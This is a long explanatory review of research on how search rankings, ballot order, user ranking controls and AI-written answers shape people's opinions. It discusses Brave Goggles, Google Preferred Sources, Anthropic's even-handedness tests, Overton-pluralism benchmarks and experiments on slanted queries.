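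The researchers gave 364 people with mild opinions a page of ten search results on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each page had five results on each side. In the "extreme" version, all five results for one side came first. In the "little bias" version, the researchers interleaved the two sides and balanced the strength of the results' stances as well as their positions. For example, one list opened with a mildly opposing page, followed by a more strongly supporting one. A "moderate" version lay in between. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page.

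About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times more likely if ranking had no effect than if it had one. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects are unlikely to explain search engine manipulation in people with mild views.

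That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "order effect", in which a reader gives more weight to a page because it ranks higher. The main test also ignored direction, so a one-point move towards zoos counted the same as a one-point move against them. A slanted ranking could push the two groups in opposite directions without changing the average size of the movement, and the test would miss it.

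When the researchers looked at direction, in an analysis they had not planned, order seemed to matter. With the extreme ranking, opinions moved by +0.50 if supporting pages came first and by −0.17 if opposing pages did (p = 0.01). With the interleaved ranking, the shifts were +0.13 and +0.11 respectively. Each average comes from only about 60 people, so the apparent benefit of interleaving is uncertain, but it is consistent with the election experiment.

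This effect seems to have come from which pages people opened. People opened the first result about 55% of the time and the sixth about 15%. With the extreme ranking, supporting pages made up 74% of what people opened when those pages came first and 32% when they came last. The larger the share of supporting pages among those someone opened, the more that person's opinion moved towards the supporting side (r = 0.34). Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from both sides, which side ranked higher made no detectable difference. The correlation may partly exist because people clicked on the side they were already warming to, although their opinions beforehand did not predict what they opened.

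If this is right, interleaving helps people who open several results, because their first few clicks then cover both sides, but it does little for someone who opens only one. It would also help explain the stronger result in the election experiment, where the slanted lists put 15 web pages favouring one candidate before the first page favouring the other. A reader could look through two full pages of results without seeing the opposing case.

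A more recent experiment, reported in *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), adds little about sequence. In it, 483 Americans used a search results page and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same question, in one order or the other. In the statistical model, the terms for how the sequence affected later attitude changes were not significant. Attitudes stayed the same for 41.2% of those who began with the results page and 41.6% of those who began with the podcast. The paper reports that people who started with the results page changed their attitudes less (p = 0.034), a very small effect (d = −0.10), but that coefficient describes a difference between the groups' attitudes before either had read or heard anything. Each participant's two sources also leaned the same way, so the experiment could not show whether encountering one side first matters.

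### Rotation on ballot papers

The best-documented use of rotation outside the laboratory is in elections. The Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Order* (2025) lists several ways in which American states order candidates, including alphabetical order, party affiliation, a random draw and rotation between districts. It puts the effect of ballot position at from a few percentage points to more than 10%.

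California holds a lottery to draw the letters of the alphabet in random order, then lists candidates on the ballot in that order. For statewide offices, officials also rotate the names from one assembly district to the next, so that a different candidate comes first. Ho and Imai (2008) used the lottery as a natural experiment to study elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, every kind of candidate benefited from coming first. Major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points, while minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote. The effect was largest in nonpartisan races, at three points.

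Rotation divides that advantage among the candidates rather than removing it. In a race with four candidates and 80 equally sized districts, each candidate would be listed first in 20. If being listed first is worth three points, everyone gains 0.75 points statewide and no one's lead changes. In practice, the gains cancel only approximately, because turnout varies between districts and some candidates benefit more from the top place than others.

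California draws lots for the order of names but, as Miller notes in *Election by Lottery* (2010), does not rotate them in local elections, so the same candidate comes first on every ballot. Every candidate has an equal chance in the draw, but the winner gets the whole advantage of coming first. According to Kellogg Insight's *First Among Equals*, Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that coming first raised a candidate's chance of winning local office by almost five percentage points. An answer engine would have the same problem if it drew a random order once, stored the answer and gave it to everyone who asked. To avoid this, it would need to draw a new order for each reader.

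Meredith and Salant note that rotation is expensive to administer and confuses voters. Rotating answers on a screen avoids most of the expense but might still cause confusion, since someone who repeats a question may wonder why the answer has changed. Layout can also matter when the order is random. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* finds that some voters who are asked to rank several candidates fill in their rankings in a pattern that follows the design of the ballot, which can affect results even when the order is fully random.

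Most of this research covers only the effect of being listed first. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot Order Effects* notes that the difference between first and second place could be small. This matters for alternation because the side that isn't listed first is always second.

### The average reader and the individual reader

Suppose an answer presents the cases for and against a policy, and whichever comes first shifts readers' support 5 points in its direction on a 100-point scale. Everyone would otherwise end up at 50. If the case in favour always comes first, everyone ends up at 55. If the engine shuffles the order, half the readers end up at 55 and half at 45. The average is back at 50, so shuffling has removed the average shift entirely. But the order has still moved each reader 5 points, and people who read the same facts in different orders are now 10 points apart.

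How much this matters depends on the decision. An election adds up everyone's choices, so influences that cancel across voters may leave the result unchanged. But a decision about drinking raw milk affects the person who makes it, so someone who falls ill after reading the benefits first isn't helped by another reader having seen the harms first.

For the biases to cancel, the two orders must also move readers equally. In the election experiment, the slanted rankings produced net movements of 23.8 points towards Miliband and 14.5 points towards Cameron. Giving each reader one of these rankings at random would have left an average tilt of 4.6 points towards Miliband, close to the 3.3 points under alternation. Although the two designs would have had similar effects on the total vote, the groups shown opposite slanted rankings were 2.7 points apart on the eleven-point preference scale after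 searching, whereas the alternating list showed every reader both sides early on.

For a list, then, mixing the sides within each reader's results is better than giving different readers opposite slants. But 23% of people who saw the alternating list still changed their vote, compared with 26% of those who saw a slanted list without an alert. Many of them presumably learned something from the pages, which is what a search is for, but the counts don't distinguish them from any who were swayed by whichever page came first.

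### Why a paragraph is harder to alternate than a list

A system can reorder search results without changing their text, but the sentences in a paragraph depend on one another. A "however" or an "it" may make no sense in a new position, so the model has to rewrite the text, which can change the emphasis as well as the order.

Swapping the order of two facts can steer the reader even when nothing else changes. "Some people prefer the taste of raw milk, but it can carry E. coli" reads as a warning, while "Raw milk can carry E. coli, but some people prefer the taste" plays the danger down. The word "but" stresses whichever fact comes second, so putting a side first can weaken it. Alternating between sides sentence by sentence produces a string of these reversals, and the paragraph still needs an opening and an ending.

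Readers also have less control over the order in which they read a paragraph than a list of links. Someone who distrusts the first link can skip to the third, but a short answer encourages reading from start to finish. Podcasts offer even less control. Wang, He and colleagues observe that listeners usually have little control over what they hear next.

One solution is to give each side its own block of text, as in a list, so that the system can swap the blocks without rewriting them. Another is to write two complete versions with opposite orders and show each to half the readers. The second method requires checking that both versions state the same facts with the same confidence, and each reader still sees only one order. No known experiment has compared either method with an ordinary paragraph.

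Shuffling the links around a summary does not substitute for balancing the summary. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, slanted summaries shifted attitudes even when the results beside them were balanced and shuffled.

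## Letting users control the ranking

Alternating and shuffling still leave the order to the company that runs the engine. Some search engines instead let users choose which sites to favour, and some chat systems accept lasting instructions about how to write. These controls act at different stages, and some change only the links.

### Raising, lowering and blocking sites

Kagi, a subscription search engine without advertising, has one of the simplest ways to let users control the ranking. According to Kagi's *Website Info & Personalized Results*, a user can open a menu beside any result and choose to block that website, lower it, leave it at normal, raise it or pin it to the top. Kagi applies the setting to later searches, though the user can switch personalisation off for a single search.

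These settings can also affect Kagi's written answers. Kagi Assistant is a chat system with language models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AlternativeTo's *Kagi's Assistant is now available to all users*, it supports the user's site rankings and Lenses, which are filters that narrow a search. Pinning a site can therefore change what the model reads before it writes. If the user turns web access off, the model relies on its training and the rankings have no effect.

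DuckDuckGo only lets users block sites, up to five in total. Blocking a site also removes any Instant Answer (a short reply shown with the links) drawn from that site. This gets rid of an unwanted answer but does not change the emphasis of any other.

Brave, a browser company with its own search index, gives users two ways to change the ranking. Rerank is a panel on the results page where users give sites a thumbs up or a thumbs down. According to Brave's *Rerank*, a raised site moves up, while a discarded site never becomes a candidate for the final results. Goggles, which Brave introduced in June 2022, are longer sets of rules that anyone can write, publish or copy. Examples include "News from the left" and "News from the right".

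Brave's Answer with AI feature takes "some (though not all)" of its information from the re-ranked results, according to Brave's *Introducing Rerank*, so a site that a user has discarded might still influence the written answer above the list. Developers who build their own answer engines on Brave's index can apply the rules more directly by using Goggles with Brave's LLM Context service, which supplies search material to language models. The rules then take effect before the material reaches a model.

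### One set of rules on one list

A Goggle is a text file with one instruction per line. Each instruction boosts, downranks or discards pages from a particular site or pages whose web address contains a particular pattern. Boosts and downranks have a strength from 1 to 10. If two instructions conflict, a discard normally wins, a boost beats a downrank, and a higher strength beats a lower one.

Suppose a hobby cheesemaker wants better recipes and writes four rules: boost a cheesemaking blog by 3, boost a farming magazine by 2, downrank a health agency by 2, and discard a paywalled newspaper. Months later, they ask what to know about raw milk. Brave's guide gives no formula for converting strengths into positions, so this example assumes that a boost multiplies a page's score by the rule's strength and a downrank divides the score by it.

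| Page | Position on raw milk | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency on bacteria | Against | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Newspaper on an outbreak | Against | 0.80 | 2 | – | Removed |
| University on pasteurisation | Against | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Farming magazine on nutrition | For | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Law site on sales rules | Neutral | 0.40 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 |
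| Cheesemaking blog on flavour | For | 0.30 | 6 | 0.90 | 2 |

If the engine writes its answer from the top three pages, the user's ranking rules change its sources from three pages against raw milk to two in favour and one against. Someone who reads the list can still find the health agency's page in fourth place, but someone who reads only the answer gets nothing from that page.

The cheesemaker did not intend to change any answer about safety. The rules were about recipes and a paywall, but a rule about a site applies to every question. Brave warns that a Goggle that works well for one query might behave unexpectedly for others, and recommends testing it on a variety of queries.

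Developers can combine up to three Goggles, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A second Goggle that boosted the health agency by 2 would override the downrank and put the agency first, with a score of 1.80. It could not restore the newspaper, because the discard would still take precedence. The rules also depend on web addresses, so a user who wants to read the best case for the other side must already know who publishes it.

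### Google's chosen outlets

Google's Preferred Sources feature first let users pick outlets to see more often in Top Stories, a group of news articles within the search results. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) announced it for the United States and India in August 2025. Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026, according to its post *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*.

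The extension did much less than the original. In its guidance for website owners, Google says that a chosen site is more likely to appear in Top Stories. For AI Overviews and AI Mode, it says only that the site's content can carry a "preferred" badge. A badge may attract a click, but it doesn't change the content of the answer. Android Authority observes that people now see Top Stories less often because of these AI features, so users benefit less often from the stronger form of the control.

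Google has since merged Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Schwartz (2026) reported the change on 1 December in *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow*. Google says that a choice of favourite "will apply across Top Stories, AI features in Search, and Discover", and that people will find it easier to see more from sites they love. This could mean that AI Overviews will draw on favourite sites more often or just that more links will carry a badge, a difference that is crucial for someone worried about steering.

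### Instructions about the writing

A standing instruction is text that a chat system adds to each new conversation, such as "give the risks before the benefits" or "use only medical journals". Kagi Assistant, for example, lets users build custom assistants with their own instructions. Unlike a site ranking, an instruction can directly change the order and emphasis of the written answer.

Written instructions to the model can be a powerful control. Xu and colleagues got one-sided summaries from GPT-4o just by telling it which side to highlight, and a user could do the same. But instructions are less predictable than filters. A block removes a site every time, whereas a model has to interpret "be sceptical of industry claims" and may apply it too loosely or in the wrong place.

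### The option without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give users at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling. Recommender systems are automated systems that suggest or prioritise information. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests.

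This option stops the company from using its guesses about the individual to rank results, but leaves its general ranking in place. If that ranking favours one side, everyone who chooses the option sees results tilted the same way. Article 38 does not require companies to make the option the default or to give users any say over which sites rank highly. The article is also easier to apply to a list of links than to a composed answer, because choosing and ordering links seems to count as prioritising information, while it is less clear that choosing an opening sentence does.

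### How many people use the controls, and to what effect

Google's figures show that use of Preferred Sources is growing, but not how many people use it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* gives totals of roughly 90,000 selected sources in December 2025 and 345,000 in May 2026. *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at 600,000 by August. These totals count each site once, however many people choose it. NDTV Profit's *Google's New 'Favorites' Button Decides What News You See* reports Google's claim that usage grew more than sevenfold in 2026, but without a starting figure, the users could still be a small minority of searchers.

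Some of this growth comes from publishers' campaigning. Google supplies a button that a website can add with two lines of code, and a reader who presses it adds the site to their list of preferred sources and returns to the article. The list therefore partly reflects which publishers asked to be on it. In *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles*, Southern (2026) argues that Google's tools reward publishers that readers already trust, which is a problem for sites readers haven't discovered yet.

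The main evidence of an effect is Google's claim that people are twice as likely to click on a preferred source. Google has not been clear about what it is comparing. *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) compares readers' clicks on a site before and after they mark it. Search Engine Journal reads the later version of the claim as a comparison with other links, and notes that Google did not explain how it measured the difference or whether it allowed for what users were looking for. Some of the extra clicks would probably have happened anyway, because people mark sites they like and may do so just as their interest is rising. Clicks also measure exposure, and Google has published nothing on whether the feature changes what readers believe.

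The companies also claim more for these controls than their documentation supports. Kagi tells users that they are "in complete control of the search algorithm", although they control only how it treats particular sites. A Brave executive says that Rerank puts users "in full control", although, according to the same announcement, it has a limited effect on AI answers. NDTV Profit reported in a headline that the Favorites button determines what news people see in Google's AI, although the button only adds a badge.

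Someone who blocks a site from a list of links can search again and see that it has gone. The effect of settings on a written answer is much harder to check, because the user cannot see which sentences would have been different without them. A user who believes that the settings have removed the bias might also read the answer less carefully. No known experiment has tested whether people overestimate these particular controls or whether overestimating them makes people easier to steer.

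### The wording of the question

Most people may never open a settings page, but everyone who uses an answer engine chooses how to word their questions. Two early experiments, published in 2024, compared people's queries in conventional search and in conversational search, where a language model replies and the user can ask follow-up questions. Participants' queries were more one-sided with the conversational system, and a model that shared and reinforced the user's view made this worse.

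These results suggest that letting users control the question can reinforce the slant in what they ask. For example, someone who asks why raw milk is healthy gets an answer about its benefits, finds it convincing and asks about more benefits. An engine can answer a slanted query more broadly, but that partly overrides what the user asked for. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

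A more recent experiment found no sign that chatting leaves people less well informed than searching. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) assigned 194 people one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear uniforms or whether governments should ban bottled water. Participants researched it with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. They listed arguments for and against before and after the task, then explained their own position.

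The search group listed 2.58 new arguments on average and the chat group 2.77. To measure critical reflection, the researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 4 on coherence and the perspectives they mentioned. The search group averaged 2.85 and the chat group 2.82. Neither difference was statistically significant. About two thirds of each group kept the same attitude, while 17.7% of the search group and 16.3% of the chat group came away with a stronger one.

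This does not overturn the earlier result, because Yu and colleagues did not measure how slanted the queries were. Participants may have asked one-sided questions and still received both sides, since the researchers found that both tools generally covered the topics well. The experiment could also have missed a small difference, as the researchers had calculated that they needed 202 people to detect a moderate one reliably. Most participants lived in South Africa, and many probably knew the main arguments already. The paper also cites a set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people developed shallower knowledge from language-model summaries than from web searches.

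The comparison casts some doubt on the idea that making more choices improves understanding. People in the search group averaged 4.23 queries and clicks, while those in the chat group averaged 3.11 prompts. These are different kinds of action, but the search group had more to decide and did not learn measurably more. People who began with strong opinions tended to list fewer new arguments and reason less critically, whichever tool they used. They may also be the most inclined to customise their sources, though the experiment did not test that.

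### Replacing the engine's tilt with the user's own

The main objection to user control is that people may use it to hear more of what they already think. A supporter of raw milk can ask a leading question, rank sites that favor it higher and tell the model to be wary of health agencies. The resulting answers are more slanted than the engine's own, which may have been slightly slanted already.

Brave's *Goggles* argues the opposite, that users can counter the biases every search engine has because of its data and algorithms. Users can do this if they know which way the bias runs, but few people in Epstein and colleagues' British election experiment noticed the slant without an alert. Users have no reason to correct a bias they don't notice, and they may introduce one by trying to correct a bias that isn't there.

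User control offers some protection against a single company moving a whole electorate. If millions of people apply different rules, one change to the engine's ranking no longer pushes all of them in the same direction. This protection depends on that many people applying rules. User control could also leave their opinions further apart than a shared ranking would, even if the average opinion stayed the same.

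Defenders of user control can reply that a tilt people choose for themselves is not the same wrong as one a company imposes on them. A user who moves a farming magazine up the ranking knows about the choice and can undo it. People already choose which newspapers to read and whose advice to trust. A company that enforced balance in its engine would have to decide which positions deserve space and how much, and would impose those judgements on users who had asked for something else.

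This is a good argument against forbidding such controls, but making it means giving up the claim that they reduce influence. The user's beliefs may shift as far as before and end up further from the evidence. That may be acceptable for a contested question of values. But whether raw milk carries dangerous bacteria does not depend on the user's preferences, and a parent who gets the answer wrong may give the milk to a child who had no say.

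The argument also covers only choices that people understand. The cheesemaker chose recipes without choosing a favourable answer about raw milk. A Goggle can contain up to 100,000 instructions, so someone who adopts a stranger's file is in effect choosing an editor, as a newspaper reader does, but without a familiar paper's name to guide them. Kagi's switch for a single search and DuckDuckGo's "Show all results" button let users easily see how a set of choices has changed the results. An answer engine could do the same by writing a second answer without the user's rules and showing both together.

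## Putting several viewpoints into one answer

An engine can also put the opposing case in the answer itself, which is the text most people read. Readers then see that case without changing a setting, opening a link or thinking of a second question. The engine must then decide which positions exist and how much room each one deserves.

### From a question to a balanced answer

An engine asked "Should shops be allowed to sell raw milk?" first has to decide whether the question is contested. It is, because people who agree about the bacteria can still disagree about how much risk a shopper should be free to take. "Can raw milk carry E. coli?" is not contested, so a two-sided answer would mislead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives an extreme example. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the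 model should say yes rather than call the question complex.

The engine then has to find the positions, for instance by grouping the pages it has retrieved or by asking a language model to list them. For raw milk it might find four: ban all sales, allow sales only at the farm, allow shops to sell it with a warning label, or allow sales without restriction. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark for telling viewpoints apart, found that leading models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a set of arguments and misread concessions. For example, a system could misread "Raw milk has its risks, but adults should be free to buy it" as an argument for a ban because it concedes the risks.

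How the engine groups the positions affects how much space each one gets, even when the evidence and the rule of equal space stay the same. If it divides a hundred words equally among the four positions, the two that would allow restricted sales get 50 words between them. If it merges those two into one, they get about 33.

Finally, the engine has to choose an order for the viewpoints and write the text. It can still favour one side here, for example by writing that doctors "warn" while farmers "claim".

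### Bing's two answers side by side

Microsoft's search engine Bing launched a simple version of this design in December 2017. In a blog post a few weeks later, Mir Rosenberg of the Bing product team described searching for whether hot yoga is good for you. Bing had highlighted a single answer, which read like a yoga studio's advertising and mentioned "countless benefits". Searching for whether hot yoga is bad for you brought up an answer about its dangers, so anyone who searched only once got whichever side their wording favoured.

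To show both sides of a question, Bing used its existing search and question-answering systems to pick out candidate passages from web pages. Neural networks then clustered the passages by similarity and by sentiment (favourable or unfavourable). Bing ranked the passages within each cluster by relevance, sentiment and other features, giving priority to reputable sites, and displayed one passage from each side together.

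Judging sentiment was one of the main difficulties. One passage reported that caffeine helps people burn fat, which favours coffee, but existing software classified it as negative because it contained the words "burn" and "fat". The team built its own networks to handle such text.

Sentiment is a reasonable substitute for position when the question is whether something is good for you. It works less well when the question is whether raw milk should be legal to sell, because someone can write negatively about the milk and still want it to be legal. Two slots also leave no obvious place for an answer such as "it depends on your health". A more serious weakness is that ranking within each cluster finds the best passage on each side without comparing the sides, so a weak case gets as much space as a strong one unless an earlier step has excluded it. Bing said it looked for questions with several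 "valid" perspectives, but did not explain how it judged validity.

The post reports no test of whether the paired answers changed anyone's opinion. Bing planned to bring the feature to the United Kingdom within a few months, but it is unclear what happened to it after that. A later version of Bing, which used a language model, sometimes broadened the query instead. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that it turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". When 296 people used it to look up caffeine, their beliefs still followed the slant of the query.

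### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of language models now write rules for how their models answer contested questions. OpenAI forbids its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence it is. A sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has one paragraph in favour, one against and a closing sentence about the trade-off.

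These rules are defaults, so a developer building a product on OpenAI's models can, for example, tell the model to argue against affirmative action, and the product's users may not know. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, saying that outside customisation must not introduce omissions that could stop users from forming an informed opinion. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

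Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets similar aims. Claude, the company's model, should represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, prefer neutral terms and avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. It should also be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Anthropic pursues these aims through standing instructions at the start of each conversation and training that rewards answers with the desired traits.

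Anthropic tests a model by giving it pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A language model acting as grader then judges whether both responses are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views.

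| Model | Even-handed pairs | Responses acknowledging opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

In a later update on election safeguards, Anthropic gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

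The test compares answers to two different people, so a high score does not mean that any one answer is balanced. A model that wrote an excellent one-sided case for whoever asked could score close to 100%, yet each user would read only their own side. The second column is closer to what an answer engine needs, and even the best model acknowledged opposing views in fewer than half of its responses. However, many prompts asked for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, where the user may want the other side left out. The averages combine these prompts with requests to evaluate evidence, so they do not measure how often a model gives both sides to someone who only wants information.

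Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so the model graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude was more likely than GPT-5 to fail a pair if both sides got a helpful answer but one was clearer or more persuasive. OpenAI also tested its own models and found that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). That finding is compatible with GPT-5 trailing Claude on Anthropic's test. All these scores measure the text of answers, not its effect on readers.

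### Covering the range of reasonable positions

Academic researchers have proposed a more demanding standard, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a response Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. The paper distinguishes models that respond this way from models that faithfully adopt a particular perspective and models whose answers match the distribution of opinion in a population. If 70% of a population wanted to ban raw milk, a model of this last kind would support a ban in 70% of its answers, while an Overton-pluralistic model would include every reasonable position in each answer.

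Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a measurement:

coverage = positions the answer represents ÷ all positions in the window

Researchers recruited 1,208 people, representative of the United States by age, sex, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions about politics and values. Participants wrote down their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight language models represented their perspective. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one position. An answer counted as covering a position if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

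An answer can sound balanced and still represent very few of the people who disagree. On a question about limits on carbon emissions, 60 people fell into three groups: 49 wanted strict rules, eight would let companies emit, and three wanted regulation balanced against the economy. An answer from OpenAI's o4-mini stressed the benefits of strict rules and covered only the largest group. Llama 4 Maverick's answer recommended "a balanced approach" and covered only the smallest. Each scored 1/3 for covering one of the three groups. If each position counts in proportion to its supporters, o4-mini's answer scores 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick's scores 3/60, or 0.05.

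Poole-Dayan and colleagues report in a poster that average coverage over all 60 questions ranged from 0.351 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. On the 15 political questions, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. An answer that covered one position per question would average 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six positions and the models covered two or three. Even the best answers from all eight models combined covered only 0.687. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

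To score newer models without recruiting people each time, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. Its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with an average correlation of 0.88. But on the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.329 with the predicted ratings and 0.226 with people's ratings. That error is about three quarters of the gap between the best and worst models on those questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training models towards Overton pluralism, and an error this large is a serious problem for developers who do so if they rely on an automated judge.

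Coverage alone also rewards padding, since an answer that lists every conceivable position will include all the ones people support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the positions in an answer that people support. If an answer about raw milk sales gives all four positions that people support and two that nobody supports, its coverage is 4/4 and its validity is 4/6.

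A company that aims to look neutral may reduce its coverage of viewpoints. Among seven models, those with higher coverage on political questions tended to be rated more slanted by people in a separate study (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the result is a reason not to use perceived neutrality as the only target.

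Coverage also depends on the ratings of people who already hold a view. They can judge whether the answer represents their view, but their ratings do not measure how the answer would influence someone undecided.

### How slanted questions lead to slanted beliefs

Leung and Urminsky did measure beliefs. In 21 studies with 9,906 participants, they examined whether people's existing beliefs slant their queries, whether the results then reinforce those beliefs, and whether broader results or answers would help. They preregistered 14 of the studies, recording their plans before collecting data.

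In Study 1a, 768 people rated their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged 9% to 34% of the terms one-sided, depending on the topic. On every topic, the direction of the terms correlated weakly with what people already believed (r = 0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 in Study 1b, in which 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm a belief, so most of the slant appears unintentional.

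The next studies tested how slanted queries affect beliefs. In Studies 2a to 2f, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", to enter into Google. Beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the term on all six topics, by d = 0.29 for crime rates and up to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In Study 2g, 674 people wrote their own queries about a food or drink of their choice, but the search engine secretly looked up either its benefits or its risks. The two groups' average beliefs were 4.30 and 3.62. Queries also affected behaviour in Study 5, where 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who looked up benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who looked up risks.

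Study 3 replaced search results with answers that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written in response to slanted queries. The answers acknowledged the other side. For instance, the one about caffeine's benefits warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The beliefs of the 774 participants still followed the slant of the query on all four topics, so mentioning the other side is not enough to cancel a slant. The effect size (d) was about 0.5 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. Compared with Google's results, the effect was much smaller for nuclear energy but larger for crime. The studies used different participants and material, so comparing them cannot isolate how much the acknowledgement helped.

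Two studies then left the correction to the user. In Study 6, the researchers had half of 130 participants search a second time. Earlier and later beliefs correlated at 0.73 in that group and at 0.58 among those who had searched once, so the second search did not weaken the correlation, although a sample this small could have missed a modest benefit. In Study 7, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The researchers asked them to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, half of them before the search and half after they had given their opinion. The two search terms left people 1.67 points apart (5.16 against 3.49) when they were asked afterwards and 0.87 points apart (4.76 against 3.89) when they were asked first, a 48% reduction.

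The last four studies varied what people saw. In Study 8a, 333 people wrote a query about caffeine and got results for that query, for benefits, for risks or for both. Beliefs were most positive after the results for benefits, less positive after the results for both, and most negative after the results for risks or for people's own queries. The table shows the other three studies, with higher figures meaning more positive beliefs. Studies 8b and 9b asked how age affects thinking ability.

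| Study | People | Narrow version | Broad version | Average belief, narrow | Average belief, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b | 770 | Results for the user's own query | Results from both perspectives | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a (caffeine) | 193 | Results for the user's own query | The same, alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b | 793 | ChatGPT's most relevant and accurate answer | ChatGPT's balanced answer, with pros and cons | 3.40 | 3.98 |

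Study 9b most closely resembles an answer engine. Its broad and narrow versions both answered the user's own query in no more than about 250 words and differed only in the instruction given to ChatGPT. In all four studies, participants rated the broad version about as useful and relevant as the narrow one. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% expressed interest in a "Search Broadly" button, though this is weak evidence that people would use it.

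### Whether broader answers reduce steering

The difference of 0.58 points in Study 9b shows that the instruction to be broad influenced people, but not that it reduced steering. An instruction to stress the advantages of old age would presumably have raised the average too, and that would itself be steering. Which average is better depends on the evidence about age and thinking, and Leung and Urminsky did not compare either average with that evidence. The balanced version could have corrected for queries that assumed decline, or it could have given the advantages of age more space than they deserve.

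Study 4 comes closer, because it measured how strongly beliefs before the search predicted beliefs after it. Half of 751 people used their own queries about caffeine, and the other half all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among people who used their own queries, and 0.55 points among those who used the broad one. The paper estimates the gap between these slopes at 0.14 (p = 0.029), slightly more than the 0.09 implied by the two figures. Depending on which gap is used, the broad query made earlier beliefs between a seventh and a fifth less predictive of later ones.

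But a weaker link to earlier beliefs isn't always an improvement. If everyone had read the same page of scare stories about caffeine, their earlier beliefs would probably have mattered less, because the page would have pushed them all towards the same conclusion. Study 4 is evidence that a shared, broad query reduces the slant people bring with them, but it can't rule out a slant in the results they all see.

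In Study 2a, which used Google's actual results, the beliefs of people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks ended up 1.55 points apart. As a check, the researchers showed 251 other people identical results covering both sides, but told them that the results came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. The three groups' beliefs did not differ detectably (p = 0.52). Leung and Urminsky used this to confirm that the results, not the wording of the search term, had changed people's beliefs. It also suggests that an engine could remove most of the query's influence by giving everyone the same broad page, though real engines can rarely do this because they have to respond to what each person asked.

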